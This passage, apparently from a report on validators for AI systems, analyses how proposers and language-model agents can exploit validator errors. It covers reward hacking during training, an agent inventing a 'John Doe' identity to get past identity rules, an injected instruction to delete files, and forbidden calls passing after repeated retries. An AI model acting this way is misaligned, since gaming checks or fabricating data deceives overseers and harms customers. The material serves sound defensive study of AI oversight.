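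Suppose bad candidates come in 20 equally common kinds. The validator always catches 19 of them and always misses the other, so its false-acceptance rate on ordinary candidates is 5 percent. Now suppose the proposer stops producing any kind of bad candidate that the validator has rejected. After at most 19 rejections of bad candidates, only the missed kind is left, and the false-acceptance rate is 100 percent. If 30 percent of candidates are still good and the validator accepts 90 percent of those, precision is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.7), or 28 percent. This is lower than the 30 percent precision without a validator, because the validator now rejects only good candidates.

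The validator hasn't changed in this example. The 5 percent was correct for the candidates used to measure it, but the proposer now produces a different mix. This problem is separate from the ceiling on repeated sampling, which applies even if the proposer learns nothing.

Feedback can also help the proposer find good candidates, which raises *p*. If it doubles *p* to 0.6 and triples *f* to 0.15, precision rises slightly, to 90 percent. If *f* rises to 0.3 instead, precision falls to 82 percent. The outcome depends on whether the proposer more easily finds good candidates or bad ones that the validator accepts. On a hard problem, where good candidates are rare, those bad candidates may well be easier to find. More detailed feedback helps the proposer find both kinds faster.

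A sound validator is the exception, because its *f* stays at zero however well the proposer searches. The designer can then return the most detailed feedback available without weakening the guarantee. This applies to exact checks such as VAL's check of a plan or the Lean kernel's check of a proof. The guarantee covers only the specification that the validator checks. In the synthesis example, if the rule had to hold for every *x* up to 10, an exact check up to 7 would still accept *c* = 7, which fails at 8, 9 and 10.

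### Training on verdicts

A proposer may lose what it learned during a search once the search ends, but training makes the learning last. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a language model attempts many problems, an automatic validator marks each response right or wrong, and training makes responses like the accepted ones more likely. Developers train most open reasoning models this way.

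Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of the effects of these validators' mistakes in *Checking the Checkers*. They conclude that the kind of mistake matters more than how often it happens.

Random mistakes by the validator mostly slow learning down. If a good response earns a reward with probability *t* and a bad one with probability *f*, the average advantage of a good response is *t* − *f*. With *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, this advantage is 85 percent of what a perfect validator would give. If it falls to zero, the model learns nothing, and if it becomes negative, training favors wrong answers.

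The review cites an experiment by Lv and co-authors in which reversing the verdicts on 40 percent of questions lowered one model's final score on a math test only from 75.85 to 72.02 percent. Another model's training collapsed when they reversed the verdicts on 30 percent, so the simple formula doesn't predict every case. Slower learning can also lower final accuracy when the amount of training is fixed.

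Validator mistakes that a model can learn to trigger are more dangerous. Suppose 1 response in 1,000 is of a bad kind that the validator always accepts, and the validator accepts 30 percent of all other responses. In a simplified model of training, each round changes how common each kind is in proportion to how often the validator accepts it. The ratio of bad responses to others then grows by a factor of 3.3 per round, and after six rounds the bad kind makes up 58 percent of responses. Before training, it raised the overall acceptance rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, so an ordinary test of the validator could easily have missed it.

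Real training is more complicated, but Gupta and Joshi found the same general pattern. Validator errors that the model can exploit can stop its progress or destroy its performance, sometimes even when they are rare at first. A model that never produces a response that triggers an error can't learn to exploit it, which is one reason models react differently to the same validator. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a validator's errors on the model's own responses at the start and end of training.

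A trusted validator can help even if it is impractical to use at every step. In experiments by Egashira and co-authors that the review describes, using one at every tenth step turned some permanent stalls into delays. Preventing collapse required using one at every second step, and even then the model kept producing the responses that triggered the mistake.

Most of this evidence comes from math problems, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. The review found no training studies of validators for agents that carry out long tasks.

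### When to stop an adaptive search

If no sound validator is available, a designer can still limit the errors of an adaptive search by studying similar past searches. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, October 2026) presents a procedure for this. A validator that takes little compute scores each proposal, and the procedure decides which proposals to accept and when to stop. It keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted proposals that are bad, below a limit that the user sets.

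The procedure measures the evidence for each proposal with an *e-value*, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the proposal is bad. It works like the payout from a one-dollar bet that the proposal is good, where the bet makes no profit on average if the proposal is bad. A bad proposal therefore has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching an e-value of 20, since otherwise the average would exceed 1.

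To calculate e-values, the user needs records of past searches in which an expensive, trusted check has labeled each proposal good or bad. At round 12, for example, the procedure compares the new proposal's score, and possibly the few scores before it, with those of the *n* bad proposals from round 12 of past searches. For each one, it estimates *L*, the number of times likelier such scores are for a good proposal than for a bad one. Then

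e-value = (*n* + 1) × *L* of the new proposal / sum of all *n* + 1 values of *L*.

Suppose there are 99 bad proposals whose values of *L* add up to 80, and the new proposal has an *L* of 20. Its e-value is 100 × 20/100 = 20. If the new proposal were also bad, it would be interchangeable with the other 99. The 100 proposals' shares of the total add up to 1, so its share would average 1/100 and its e-value would average 1. Inaccurate estimates of *L* make the procedure miss more good proposals, but a bad proposal's e-value would still average 1.

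Comparing proposals from the same round accounts for the proposer's adaptation. If the proposer has usually found the validator's weaknesses by round 12, many bad proposals in the round-12 records will have high scores, so a high score in that round is weaker evidence that a proposal is good.

The procedure also has to allow for many chances to make a mistake. Suppose a search has up to 50 rounds, stops at its first acceptance, and limits the overall chance of a false acceptance to 10 percent. Dividing that limit equally gives each round 0.2 percent, so a proposal needs an e-value of at least 500 to be accepted. The chances of a false acceptance in each round then add up to at most 10 percent, however strongly later proposals depend on earlier verdicts.

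This threshold is very strict. An e-value can't exceed *n* + 1, so no proposal could reach 500 without at least 499 bad proposals from the same round of past searches. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labeled searches to find how far they can lower the threshold while keeping the expected error within the limit. If they can't find a suitable threshold, the procedure accepts nothing.

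In a simulation, the validator was gradually biased toward wrong answers over a search of 50 rounds. With a lowered threshold, the false discovery rate was 8.2 percent, within the 10 percent limit. Without the lowered threshold, the rate was far below the limit, so the procedure was stricter than necessary.

Another test applied the procedure to protein design. Two programs proposed protein structures over 30 rounds, guided by a fast validator. AlphaFold 3, a prediction program that is slower and uses more compute, served as the trusted check. A higher error limit let the procedure return more designs, and the observed error rate rose too. Asking for up to ten designs instead of one made little difference to the error rate.

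The main drawback is the amount of labeling required. For each of the two programs, Hegazy and colleagues labeled 300 searches of 30 rounds, or 9,000 proposals. The results also rely on AlphaFold 3's predictions, so they don't show how many designs would work in a laboratory.

The guarantee assumes that the new search resembles the recorded ones. A designer who changes the proposer, the validator or the type of task needs new records. The protein experiment drew all 300 searches from variations on the same ten design tasks, so it didn't test the procedure on an unfamiliar kind of task.

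The false discovery rate also counts a search that accepts nothing as having no errors. If a procedure with a 10 percent limit accepts one proposal in half of its searches and none in the rest, as many as 20 percent of the accepted proposals could be bad.

### Hidden tests and fresh data

A simpler remedy is to hide some tests from the proposer and use them for the final decision, as the Seldonian algorithm does with its safety data. In their programming tasks, Song and colleagues used public tests during the search and separate tests to score the final program.

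In the synthesis example, suppose again that the rule has to hold up to *x* = 10 but the visible tests go only up to 7. The search returns *c* = 7. Ten hidden tests, each with *x* chosen at random from 0 to 10, would catch the error about 96 percent of the time.

Hidden tests lose their value if the proposer learns which ones it failed, because it can then correct for those tests alone, just as it could with visible ones. Even a verdict of accept or reject reveals something, but a designer can allow for this if the search stops at the first acceptance. The proposer then makes a third submission only if the validator has rejected the first two, and it learns nothing else from the hidden data. Its submissions are therefore equivalent to a list fixed in advance, and the Bonferroni correction described earlier applies.

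For example, with 1,000 hidden cases and an allowed harm rate of 10 percent, planning for ten submissions instead of one lowers the passing threshold for observed harm from 6.1 to 4.9 percent. If the validator returned a score or a counterexample, the next submission could depend on the hidden cases in many more ways, and this correction would not be enough.

Alternatively, the designer can test each submission on fresh cases. The proposer can't have adapted to cases that nobody had drawn yet, so detailed feedback about earlier ones does no harm. The designer still has to limit the number of submissions or make each test stricter, because every submission is another chance for a bad candidate to pass by luck. Fresh cases are easy to get when a program can generate them, as with the planning tasks Corrêa and colleagues used, but hard to get when each case is a patient.

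Neither remedy catches an error that every test misses, as can happen when the same programmer writes both the visible and the hidden tests.

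## Validators for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts through *tool calls*, short structured requests such as "refund $120 on order 1182" that ordinary software carries out. The model is the proposer. A program outside the model receives each call before it runs, and the designer can put a validator in that program to approve the call, block it or send it back for revision. The validator belongs outside the model because the model reads the rules in its instructions as text, like the rest of its input, and a persuasive user or a document with hidden instructions can lead it to ignore them.

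### What each kind of check needs to know

Suppose a shop allows refunds of up to $100. A fixed rule will always block an agent's call to issue a $120 refund. But it would pass a $60 refund that the customer never asked for, because the amount is within the limit.

A *model judge* is a second request to a language model, with the conversation also included in the input. It might detect that the customer only wanted a delivery date, but it can misinterpret the conversation, and it may give a different verdict on the same refund call if run again. A simulation runs the call on a copy of the shop's system, which can reveal, for example, that the refund would also cancel the customer's subscription.

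| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The call, trusted records and a written rule | A permitted call that is wrong in this case |
| Model judge | The call, the conversation and rules in plain language | Facts missing from the conversation, and mistakes it shares with the proposer |
| Simulation | An accurate model of the system and its current state | Effects that the model leaves out or that come after the simulation ends |

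### Blocking and revising

Like LLM-Modulo, most designs let the model revise a rejected call, which is called a *block-and-revise loop*. How much this helps depends on how often the model then finds a permitted way to finish the task. Suppose an agent finishes all of its 100 tasks but breaks a rule in 40, and a validator would block 36 of those 40. If the agent finds a permitted way to finish a fifth of the blocked tasks, it completes about 7 of them and the other 29 go to the fallback. Violations fall from 40 to 4, but the number of tasks finished within the rules rises only from 60 to 67.

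As in repeated sampling, each revision also gives a forbidden call another chance to pass. If a judge misses such a call one time in ten, and its misses are independent, an agent that keeps submitting the call has a 27 percent chance of getting it through within three tries. When the attempts run out, the system should use the fallback instead of running the call.

### OperAItor: agents in a simulated chemical plant

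*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares fixed rules, a model judge and simulation on the same simulated plant, which turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen in a reactor, then separates the liquids in a distillation column. Eight ordinary controllers run the plant, and 11 safety interlocks override them when, for example, the pressure gets too high. The agent can change a controller's target or the feed rate, start a standby pump or request emergency cooling, but it can't switch off an interlock.

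Vyas and Mercangöz wrote 20 scenarios, each with one to three faults, such as a failed pump, a leak or a loss of cooling. Without an agent, the plant stops in 18 of the 20. The usual fallback here is to send no new command, so rejecting a good plan can be as harmful as accepting a bad one.

All five settings first reject malformed commands. They then differ as follows:

- **No validation.** The first well-formed plan runs.
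- **Model judge.** The model that wrote the plan reviews it in a second call.
- **Simulation.** A copy of the plant runs the plan forward for 30 minutes. If no plan restores normal operation, the validator uses the best one, provided it beats doing nothing.
- **Fixed checks.** The agent files a record with each command, giving its evidence, the hazard and the procedure it followed. A program checks that the record is complete, that the evidence exists in a trusted log, and that the agent may take this action in the plant's current condition.
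- **Fixed checks and simulation.** The program also rejects a plan if a 30-minute simulation crosses a safety limit or cuts the safety margin too far.

The last setting defines the margin as 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. A plan may lower the margin by at most 0.2 compared with doing nothing. The pressure in the column is normally 1.0 bar, and its limit is 1.35 bar. If the pressure would reach 1.14 bar with no action, the margin is (1.35 − 1.14)/0.35 = 0.6. A plan then fails if it would push the pressure above 1.21 bar, where the margin is 0.4.

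A rejected plan goes back to the agent with the reasons, and the agent can submit up to four plans per decision. The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios ended in a plant stop.

| Model | No validation | Model judge | Simulation | Fixed checks | Fixed checks and simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, deciding repeatedly | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
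| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the top row, the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other rows, it acted once per fault, then again only after a new serious alarm or pump failure. The two procedures also diagnosed faults differently, so only results within a row are directly comparable.

The largest improvement was for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, which had 13 stops without validation and 7 with fixed checks. In four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without validation but started the standby pump within two and a half minutes with fixed checks. Blocking bad plans can't make an agent issue a command, so it can't explain all of the improvement. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that filling in the record and reading the reasons for rejection may have guided the model toward a useful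 command, but they didn't test the checks separately from that guidance.

The model judge made Llama perform slightly worse. It also made GPT-5 nano perform worse when the agent made repeated decisions, because the judge approved some plans that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped.

Almost every setting failed in the same seven scenarios, which probably explains why so many entries in the table are 7. Four of these scenarios involved a loss of condenser cooling, and a separate search found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits in any of the four. A validator can't improve the outcome if the proposer has nothing good to propose. The more capable models left little for any validator to improve.

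Simulation was most useful when a plan looked sensible but harmed another part of the plant. In one scenario, a drum was leaking liquid, and GPT-5 nano without validation lowered the drum's target level. This drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes with no agent. With simulation, the agent instead reduced the feed and drew less liquid from the drum, which kept the plant running until the leak ended.

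However, the simulator used for checking was an exact copy of the plant and started from its true state. Operators of a real plant would have only an approximate model and imperfect measurements, so these results are a best case for checking by simulation.

The plant's clock also stopped while the agent and validator worked. The table shows how much computing GPT-5 nano used under the procedure with fewer decisions.

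| Setting | Tokens for 20 scenarios | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No validation | 0.9 million | 8 |
| Model judge | 2.7 million | 20 |
| Simulation | 2.8 million | 118 |
| Fixed checks | 4.8 million | 28 |
| Fixed checks and simulation | 8.0 million | 99 |

All 100 of these runs cost only $1.58 in total, but the time per decision could matter a great deal. Mistral 7B, running on a local processor, took an average of 405 seconds per decision with simulation. In the scenario where the pump that returns liquid to the column fails, the plant stops about 410 seconds later. If the plant had kept running while the agent decided, the agent would probably have acted too late.

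Vyas and Mercangöz did not label the rejected plans as good or bad, so the study gives no rate of false rejection. The reasons for rejection suggest that some were false, because the fixed checks mostly found faults in the records, such as a missing or out-of-order procedural step, and a plan with a faulty record can still contain a useful command. When GPT-5 nano decided repeatedly, the simulation setting accepted its first plan in only 3 percent of decisions, though a rejected plan could still run later as the best one available.

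Each combination of model, setting and scenario ran only once, so a difference of one or two stops, such as the extra one for Qwen3 8B with fixed checks, could easily be due to chance.

### The Verifier Tax: customer-service agents

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested a block-and-revise loop on τ-bench, in which simulated customers ask an agent to change flight bookings or shop orders. The agent must follow a written policy, such as verifying the customer's identity before changing anything.

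Sah and colleagues compared an agent that acted directly with two that also had a planning step and a verifier. One verifier received only general advice, and the other received the policy rules as well. The same language model filled every role. They ran each of 165 tasks three times for every combination of two models and three designs, for a total of 2,970 conversations. They counted a success as safe only if the agent broke no rule while completing the task.

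| Model and tasks | Success, acting directly | Success, policy verifier | Safe success, acting directly | Safe success, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

The verifier hardly changed overall success. It raised safe success in three of the four rows, but always to less than 5 percent, and the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. The verifier did about as well without the policy, with a best safe success rate of 5.3 percent.

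Most violations by GPT-OSS-20B on retail tasks involved invented identifiers. In one conversation, the customer didn't want to share personal details, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postal code 12345. The shop's software accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1 percent of this model's forbidden calls on retail tasks. Yet their audit found an invented identifier or similar fault in 93.7 percent of the model's retail conversations, counting all three designs. These figures are hard to reconcile because only a third of those conversations had no verifier, so at least 90 percent of the conversations with one must also have contained such a fault. They also report only three rejections on safety grounds for this model's retail tasks. The verifier and the audit probably used different definitions of a violation,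 so the 94.1 percent figure is a poor measure of how many invented identifiers got through.

The loop also had an unsafe fallback. After three rejections in a row, the system ran the agent's last proposal anyway so that the conversation could continue. This had little effect on the results because it happened in only 28 of the 1,980 conversations with a verifier. In those 28, the verifier returned the same reason all three times, which suggests that more attempts wouldn't have helped. With real payments, though, an agent could get a forbidden call executed by repeating it.

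Rejections alone were associated with only a small drop in success. The agents succeeded, safely or not, in 21.3 percent of conversations with neither rejections nor software errors, 18.7 percent of those with only rejections, and 7.7 percent of those with both. Some of this difference may arise because harder tasks produce more rejections and errors.

Sah and colleagues studied longer interactions by varying the number of turns an agent was allowed. In a separate test on retail tasks, GPT-OSS-20B's success rose from 3.2 percent with 15 turns to 5.2 percent with 30, and did not improve further with up to 80. Safe success stayed near zero at every limit. For GLM-4-9B on airline tasks, the policy verifier led by 20.7 to 17.3 percent with a 15-turn limit but trailed by 25.3 to 28.7 percent with a 30-turn limit. Results varied by several points between runs, so this reversal is weak evidence.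 The tasks were the same length at every limit, so the study can't show whether a verifier does more harm or good as tasks get longer.

### Exact checks on commands and edits

Some mistakes are simple enough for a program to detect. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a checker on 9,930 shell commands, of which 1,986 were valid. Althoubi broke the rest by naming a program that didn't exist, spoiling the syntax or adding an option that the program didn't have. The checker caught 95.8 percent of the invalid commands and wrongly rejected 10.0 percent of the valid ones.

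The checks for missing programs and bad syntax caught half of the invalid commands and rejected no valid ones. The check on options relied on each program's help pages, which are often incomplete, and it caused all 198 false rejections. Skipping the most ambiguous type of option cut false rejections to 7.0 percent without reducing the share of errors caught. But none of the invalid commands contained an error of that type, so the test couldn't show how many errors skipping it would let through.

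Four in five commands in this test were invalid, probably far more than a good agent would produce. If only 50 in 1,000 commands were invalid, a validator with the same error rates would reject about 48 invalid commands and 95 valid ones, so about two in three rejections would be mistakes. To address this, Althoubi proposes blocking a command only when it fails an exact check, and only warning the agent when an option looks suspicious.

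Many invalid commands would produce an error message anyway, and the agent could then correct them. An edit that changes the wrong part of a file is more dangerous because nothing reports an error. Althoubi tested 640 edits to 224 Python files after changing the files in ways that might happen between an agent reading a file and editing it, such as moving lines up or down or changing the indentation.

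| How the edit finds its place | Correct edits | Edits in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Line number | 0% | 99.1% |
| Exact quotation of the old text | 17.6% | 0% |
| Closest match to the old text | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Closest match, refusing when unsure | 51% | About 0.01% |

The cautious method in the bottom row accepts an inexact match only if it is very close and clearly better than the next best. It misplaced one edit in 8,320 trials, which also included unchanged files and other types of edit. It refuses many edits that would have been correct, but the agent learns of each refusal and can try again. Taking the closest match without this caution became much riskier when one edit changed several places in a file, and 39 percent of those edits went wrong.

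These checks confirm only that an action can run as written, so a valid command to delete the wrong folder would pass. Althoubi tested them on just 42 commands and 9 edits written by a real model, and all of them were valid, so the study doesn't show what share of real agents' mistakes the checks would catch.

### VReAct: a pilot with fixed gates

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) used fixed checks, which they call gates, to decide whether an agent's answer was acceptable. The gates rejected empty answers, placeholders and answers of the wrong type, such as a date in response to "who". The agent had to search 20 paragraphs for facts and combine them to answer a four-step question. All 47 runs used Llama 3.1 8B, and they covered only five questions.

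Without gates, the agent never answered in 20 runs, half of them with a planning step. Each run continued until it reached a step limit or the model's provider refused further requests. With gates and no planning step, the agent answered correctly in eight runs out of ten and declined to answer in the other two. However, the second five of these runs exactly repeated the first five, so the result is in effect four correct answers out of five.

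The version with gates also had controls on the search. If the agent repeated a search, for example, the program returned the saved result with a warning. Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this control alone might have stopped the agent from searching forever, so the gates may explain only part of the improvement.

Afoud and Wu also tried model judges. Across the logged runs, gates led to eight corrected answers and judges to one. In that one case, a judge caught an answer that was just a placeholder, and Afoud and Wu could then write a gate for that mistake in three lines of code. They recommend using a judge during development and writing gates for the mistakes it keeps catching.

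Another judge reviewed the agent's plans and rejected all five, mainly because they didn't guarantee what a search would find. No plan could guarantee that, so revising the plans was pointless. The pilot produced no wrong final answers, so it can't show how often either type of validator would accept one.

### Why the results differ

Fixed checks made a large difference for Llama in OperAItor and in the VReAct pilot, while the verifier in the τ-bench study helped little. This is partly because the weakest agents failed in ways that simple structure could fix. One didn't act when a pump failed, and another didn't stop searching. The customer-service agents did act and stop, but they often broke rules, which is harder to correct by prompting them to try again.

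The validators also had different information. To catch an invented customer number, a validator needs access to the numbers the customer or the database has supplied. OperAItor's fixed checks similarly compared the agent's evidence with a trusted log. The τ-bench verifier had to infer from text whether a number had been supplied. Sah and colleagues propose a program that would reject any identifier not found earlier in the conversation's records, but they didn't test one.

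A validator can also catch most forbidden calls and still miss at least one in many conversations. Althoubi scored each command separately, while Sah and colleagues counted a whole conversation as unsafe after one violation. If a validator catches 94 percent of forbidden calls and an agent attempts ten in a conversation, the chance of catching all ten is about 54 percent, assuming the misses are independent.

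The model judges did poorly in all three studies that used them, but each judge was the same model as the proposer and probably shared some of its mistakes. The results are therefore weak evidence about how a stronger judge, or one with better information, would perform. The studies also changed several things at once, so a designer could learn more by first testing an agent that receives the validator's criticism but is never blocked, and then one whose calls the validator blocks without explanation.

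### AWS: fixed rules and automated reasoning

In December 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced Policy, a feature of AgentCore, its platform for running agents. According to AWS's *Latest AgentCore innovations help customers build, deploy, and scale production-ready AI agents* (2025), Policy blocks unauthorized actions in real time with deterministic controls outside the agent's code. Customers can write the rules in ordinary language, and the service converts them into Cedar, a formal policy language (S&P Global, 2026). The rules are then fixed, so the same call in the same circumstances always gets the same verdict.

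A year later, AWS released a preview of Greenlight, which helps companies write and check such rules. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), Greenlight starts by denying the agent access to every tool and network address, and the company decides which to allow. A language model drafts rules from the company's procedures, security standards and records of past calls. People approve the rules, and a program outside the agent enforces them.

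Greenlight checks the rules with *automated reasoning*, which uses logic to establish whether a statement holds in every case that a model of the system allows. For example, one rule might limit refunds to $100 while another lets the agent issue store credit, which a customer can exchange for cash. Testing refunds would never reveal this way around the limit. Automated reasoning could find it and return it as a counterexample, but only if the model of the system includes the exchange for cash.

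AWS executives have described the guarantee differently. At the launch, chief executive Matt Garman claimed that the logic leaves no way for an agent to break a specified rule, according to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*. Bice, another AWS executive, was more careful in an interview with Computertrends, saying that the proof covers only the rules and the system that the company has specified and modeled. Greenlight can detect that the legal and finance departments' rules conflict, but people have to decide which should prevail. Bice also called it one tool among several and said there was no miracle solution for AI safety.

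Bice's account is more accurate. A language model drafts the rules, so a formal rule can differ from what the company meant, much as a theorem's statement in Lean can differ from its statement in English.

Garman also argued that an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent per step would have about a 35 percent chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error. (The exact figure is 37 percent.) Greenlight can stop errors that break a rule, but the agent still has to find another way to finish the task. Other errors go through.

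### Google: a model judge for intent and rules

Google's semantic governance policies, in preview in November 2026, use a language model as the validator. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, the validator receives the user's request, the conversation, the available tools, the company's rules and the proposed call. It approves the call only if it fits the user's request and obeys the rules, which stay in plain English rather than being translated into a formal language. If the validator rejects a call, a gateway between the agent and its model removes the call and sends the agent a denial with an explanation.

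Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* gives Google's example of an agent that works for a finance team. Its one rule is that unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the company's controller and blocks one to an outside investor. Then the agent reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete some draft forecasts. The rule doesn't mention deletion, but the judge blocks the call because the user never asked for the forecasts to be deleted.

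A fixed rule could handle the email addresses, but it would be hard to write one in advance that covered every action the user didn't want. Google also gives a $75 refund limit as an example of a rule for the judge, but a company would do better to enforce that limit with a fixed rule, which can't misread the amount.

Google warns that the judge's verdicts may vary because a language model produces them. It advises companies to keep their other controls and to include in the agent's instructions any fact that a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release. The judge doesn't evaluate *streamed* responses, which the model sends piece by piece as it writes, so the policies don't protect an agent that receives its tool calls that way.

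Both companies let customers try rules before enforcing them. Greenlight shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked, and Google offers a dry-run mode that reports verdicts without enforcing them. A customer can use either to count how many legitimate calls its validator would reject. Measuring false acceptances takes more work because ordinary records may contain very few forbidden calls, so somebody has to write realistic ones to test.

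## What an approved decision can still get wrong

Even if a company's validator applied its rules perfectly, some of the decisions it approved would still turn out badly. It takes separate evidence to show that a decision passed the check, that it meets the specification, and that it is good.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The decision passed the check | A log showing that the validator accepted this exact decision and that the system then carried it out unchanged |
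| The decision meets the specification | A proof that the validator is sound, or a measured false-acceptance rate, and reason to trust its data and its model of the world |
| The decision is good | Review of the specification by people who know the work, and records of how approved decisions turned out |

### Four gaps between the check and the road

Suppose a haulage company uses a program to plan truck routes and a validator to check every route against the company's two rules. No truck may cross a bridge whose weight limit it exceeds, and trucks over 18 tonnes may not use residential streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

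The specification can omit something. The shortest route runs under a railway bridge with 4 meters of clearance, and the truck is 4.2 meters tall. Neither rule mentions height, so the validator correctly accepts the route and the truck hits the bridge. Even a better validator would accept the route, so the company needs another rule. It might learn this from an experienced driver or from the accident. A program that searches hard for short routes is especially likely to find this gap, because the road under the bridge is a shortcut that other trucks have to avoid.

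The validator's model of the world can be wrong. For example, it might predict that a truck will leave a residential street at 9:50 p.m., but roadworks delay the truck until 10:15. The validator could assume longer travel times, just as the cautious validator in the car example assumed a wet road. The company would still have to compare predicted times with actual ones to find out whether the assumed times are long enough.

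An approved decision can be wrong because the input data is false. Suppose a bridge has a limit of 40 tonnes and the company's records list a truck at 38, but the truck weighs 44 because someone added cargo after filling in the form. The validator's rule and model are both right, but it approves the crossing because it relies on the form. A scale reading would be better evidence, particularly if the proposer can't alter it, since a proposer that supplies its own data can get almost anything approved.

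Finally, someone can translate a written rule into logic incorrectly. Suppose a programmer writes the night rule as "block the truck if the hour is at least 22 and less than 6". No hour is both, so the rule never blocks anything. The "and" should be "or". One test at 11 p.m. would catch this, and so would a program that looks for any hour at which the rule applies. Neither would reveal whether "over 18 tonnes" means the truck's weight that night or its maximum licensed weight when loaded. As with a Lean proof of the wrong theorem, a person has to compare the formal version with what the rule's author meant.

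### A validator that rejected correct programs

A defective validator can also reject good candidates, and its users may not notice for years. AI companies widely used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, to compare their models. Each problem comes from a reported issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code and must write a fix. Hidden tests then check whether the fix works and breaks nothing else.

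OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 82 of the 138 problems (59.4 percent) had tests that reject correct solutions. The tests for 49 required particular details of how the fix was written, and the tests for 26 checked for features the description hadn't mentioned. The other seven had various faults.

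In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the description, so a correct solution without a function of that name would fail. Another problem describes one fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmers fixed at the same time.

The 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole set, because OpenAI chose to audit problems that models often failed. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the 82 flawed ones would make up 16 percent of the set. A perfect programmer who failed all 82 would score 83.6 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9. The audit also provides little evidence about false acceptances, which would mostly occur in problems that models appeared to solve.

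Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that wasn't in the description, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI found signs that every leading model it tested had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. A high score could therefore mean that a model remembered what the tests required, and that memory wouldn't help someone fix a new bug.

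All of this happened despite careful review. To create the set, OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. After the audit, it recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. It later withdrew that recommendation too, after finding that roughly 30 percent of its tasks were flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

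### Decisions that are safe singly and harmful together

Suppose two purchasing agents share a budget of $100,000, and their total spending must not exceed it. Before each payment, a validator checks that the payment is no larger than the balance the agent has just read.

| Step | Agent A | Agent B | Actual balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a balance of $100,000 | | $100,000 |
| 2 | | Reads a balance of $100,000 | $100,000 |
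| 3 | Passes the check and spends $60,000 | | $40,000 |
| 4 | | Passes the check and spends $60,000 | −$20,000 |

Either payment alone would have been fine. The rule applies to the total, but each check compared one payment with a balance that didn't reflect the other. If the company gave each agent its own $50,000 to spend, separate checks would be enough, but the validator would then reject a $60,000 payment even when the other agent planned to spend nothing.

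A better fix is to combine the check and the payment into one step that uses the shared balance and that only one agent can perform at a time. If agent A goes first, the balance falls to $40,000 before the validator checks agent B's payment, so the validator rejects it. If payments take days to clear, the system can reserve the money when it approves them.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives a similar example with payments of $45,000 and $60,000, and builds the repair into a general design. Each agent sees only the part of the system's state that it needs and proposes changes to a central component, which alone can see and change the whole state. This component checks each proposal against a list of rules that must always hold, and logs its decision with the reason. Sterling proves that the rules hold whatever the agents propose,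 even if someone has tampered with the agents.

The proof doesn't show that the rules match the company's real policy or that information from outside the system is accurate. If a manager pays a supplier $50,000 with a card that the system doesn't track, the recorded balance will be too high and the agents can overspend again. The designer also has to recognize which decisions affect each other. Two 30-tonne trucks may each be safe alone on a bridge that can carry 40 tonnes, but a validator that considers one route at a time could approve routes that put both trucks on the bridge at once.

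### The argument for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers hope to close these gaps well enough to give mathematical guarantees for very capable AI systems. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out the case, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI may be at least as dangerous as a faulty aircraft or nuclear plant, so its developers should have to show that the risk is below a stated level.
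2. Testing alone can't show this, because testers may miss a failure and conditions change after the test.
3. A *safety specification* can state mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
4. A *world model* can describe what effects the AI's output might have, including how uncertain they are.
5. A *verifier* can prove that the output meets the specification in the world model, or calculate an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.
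6. Together, these three components therefore give a quantified guarantee, which is as reliable as the specification and the world model.

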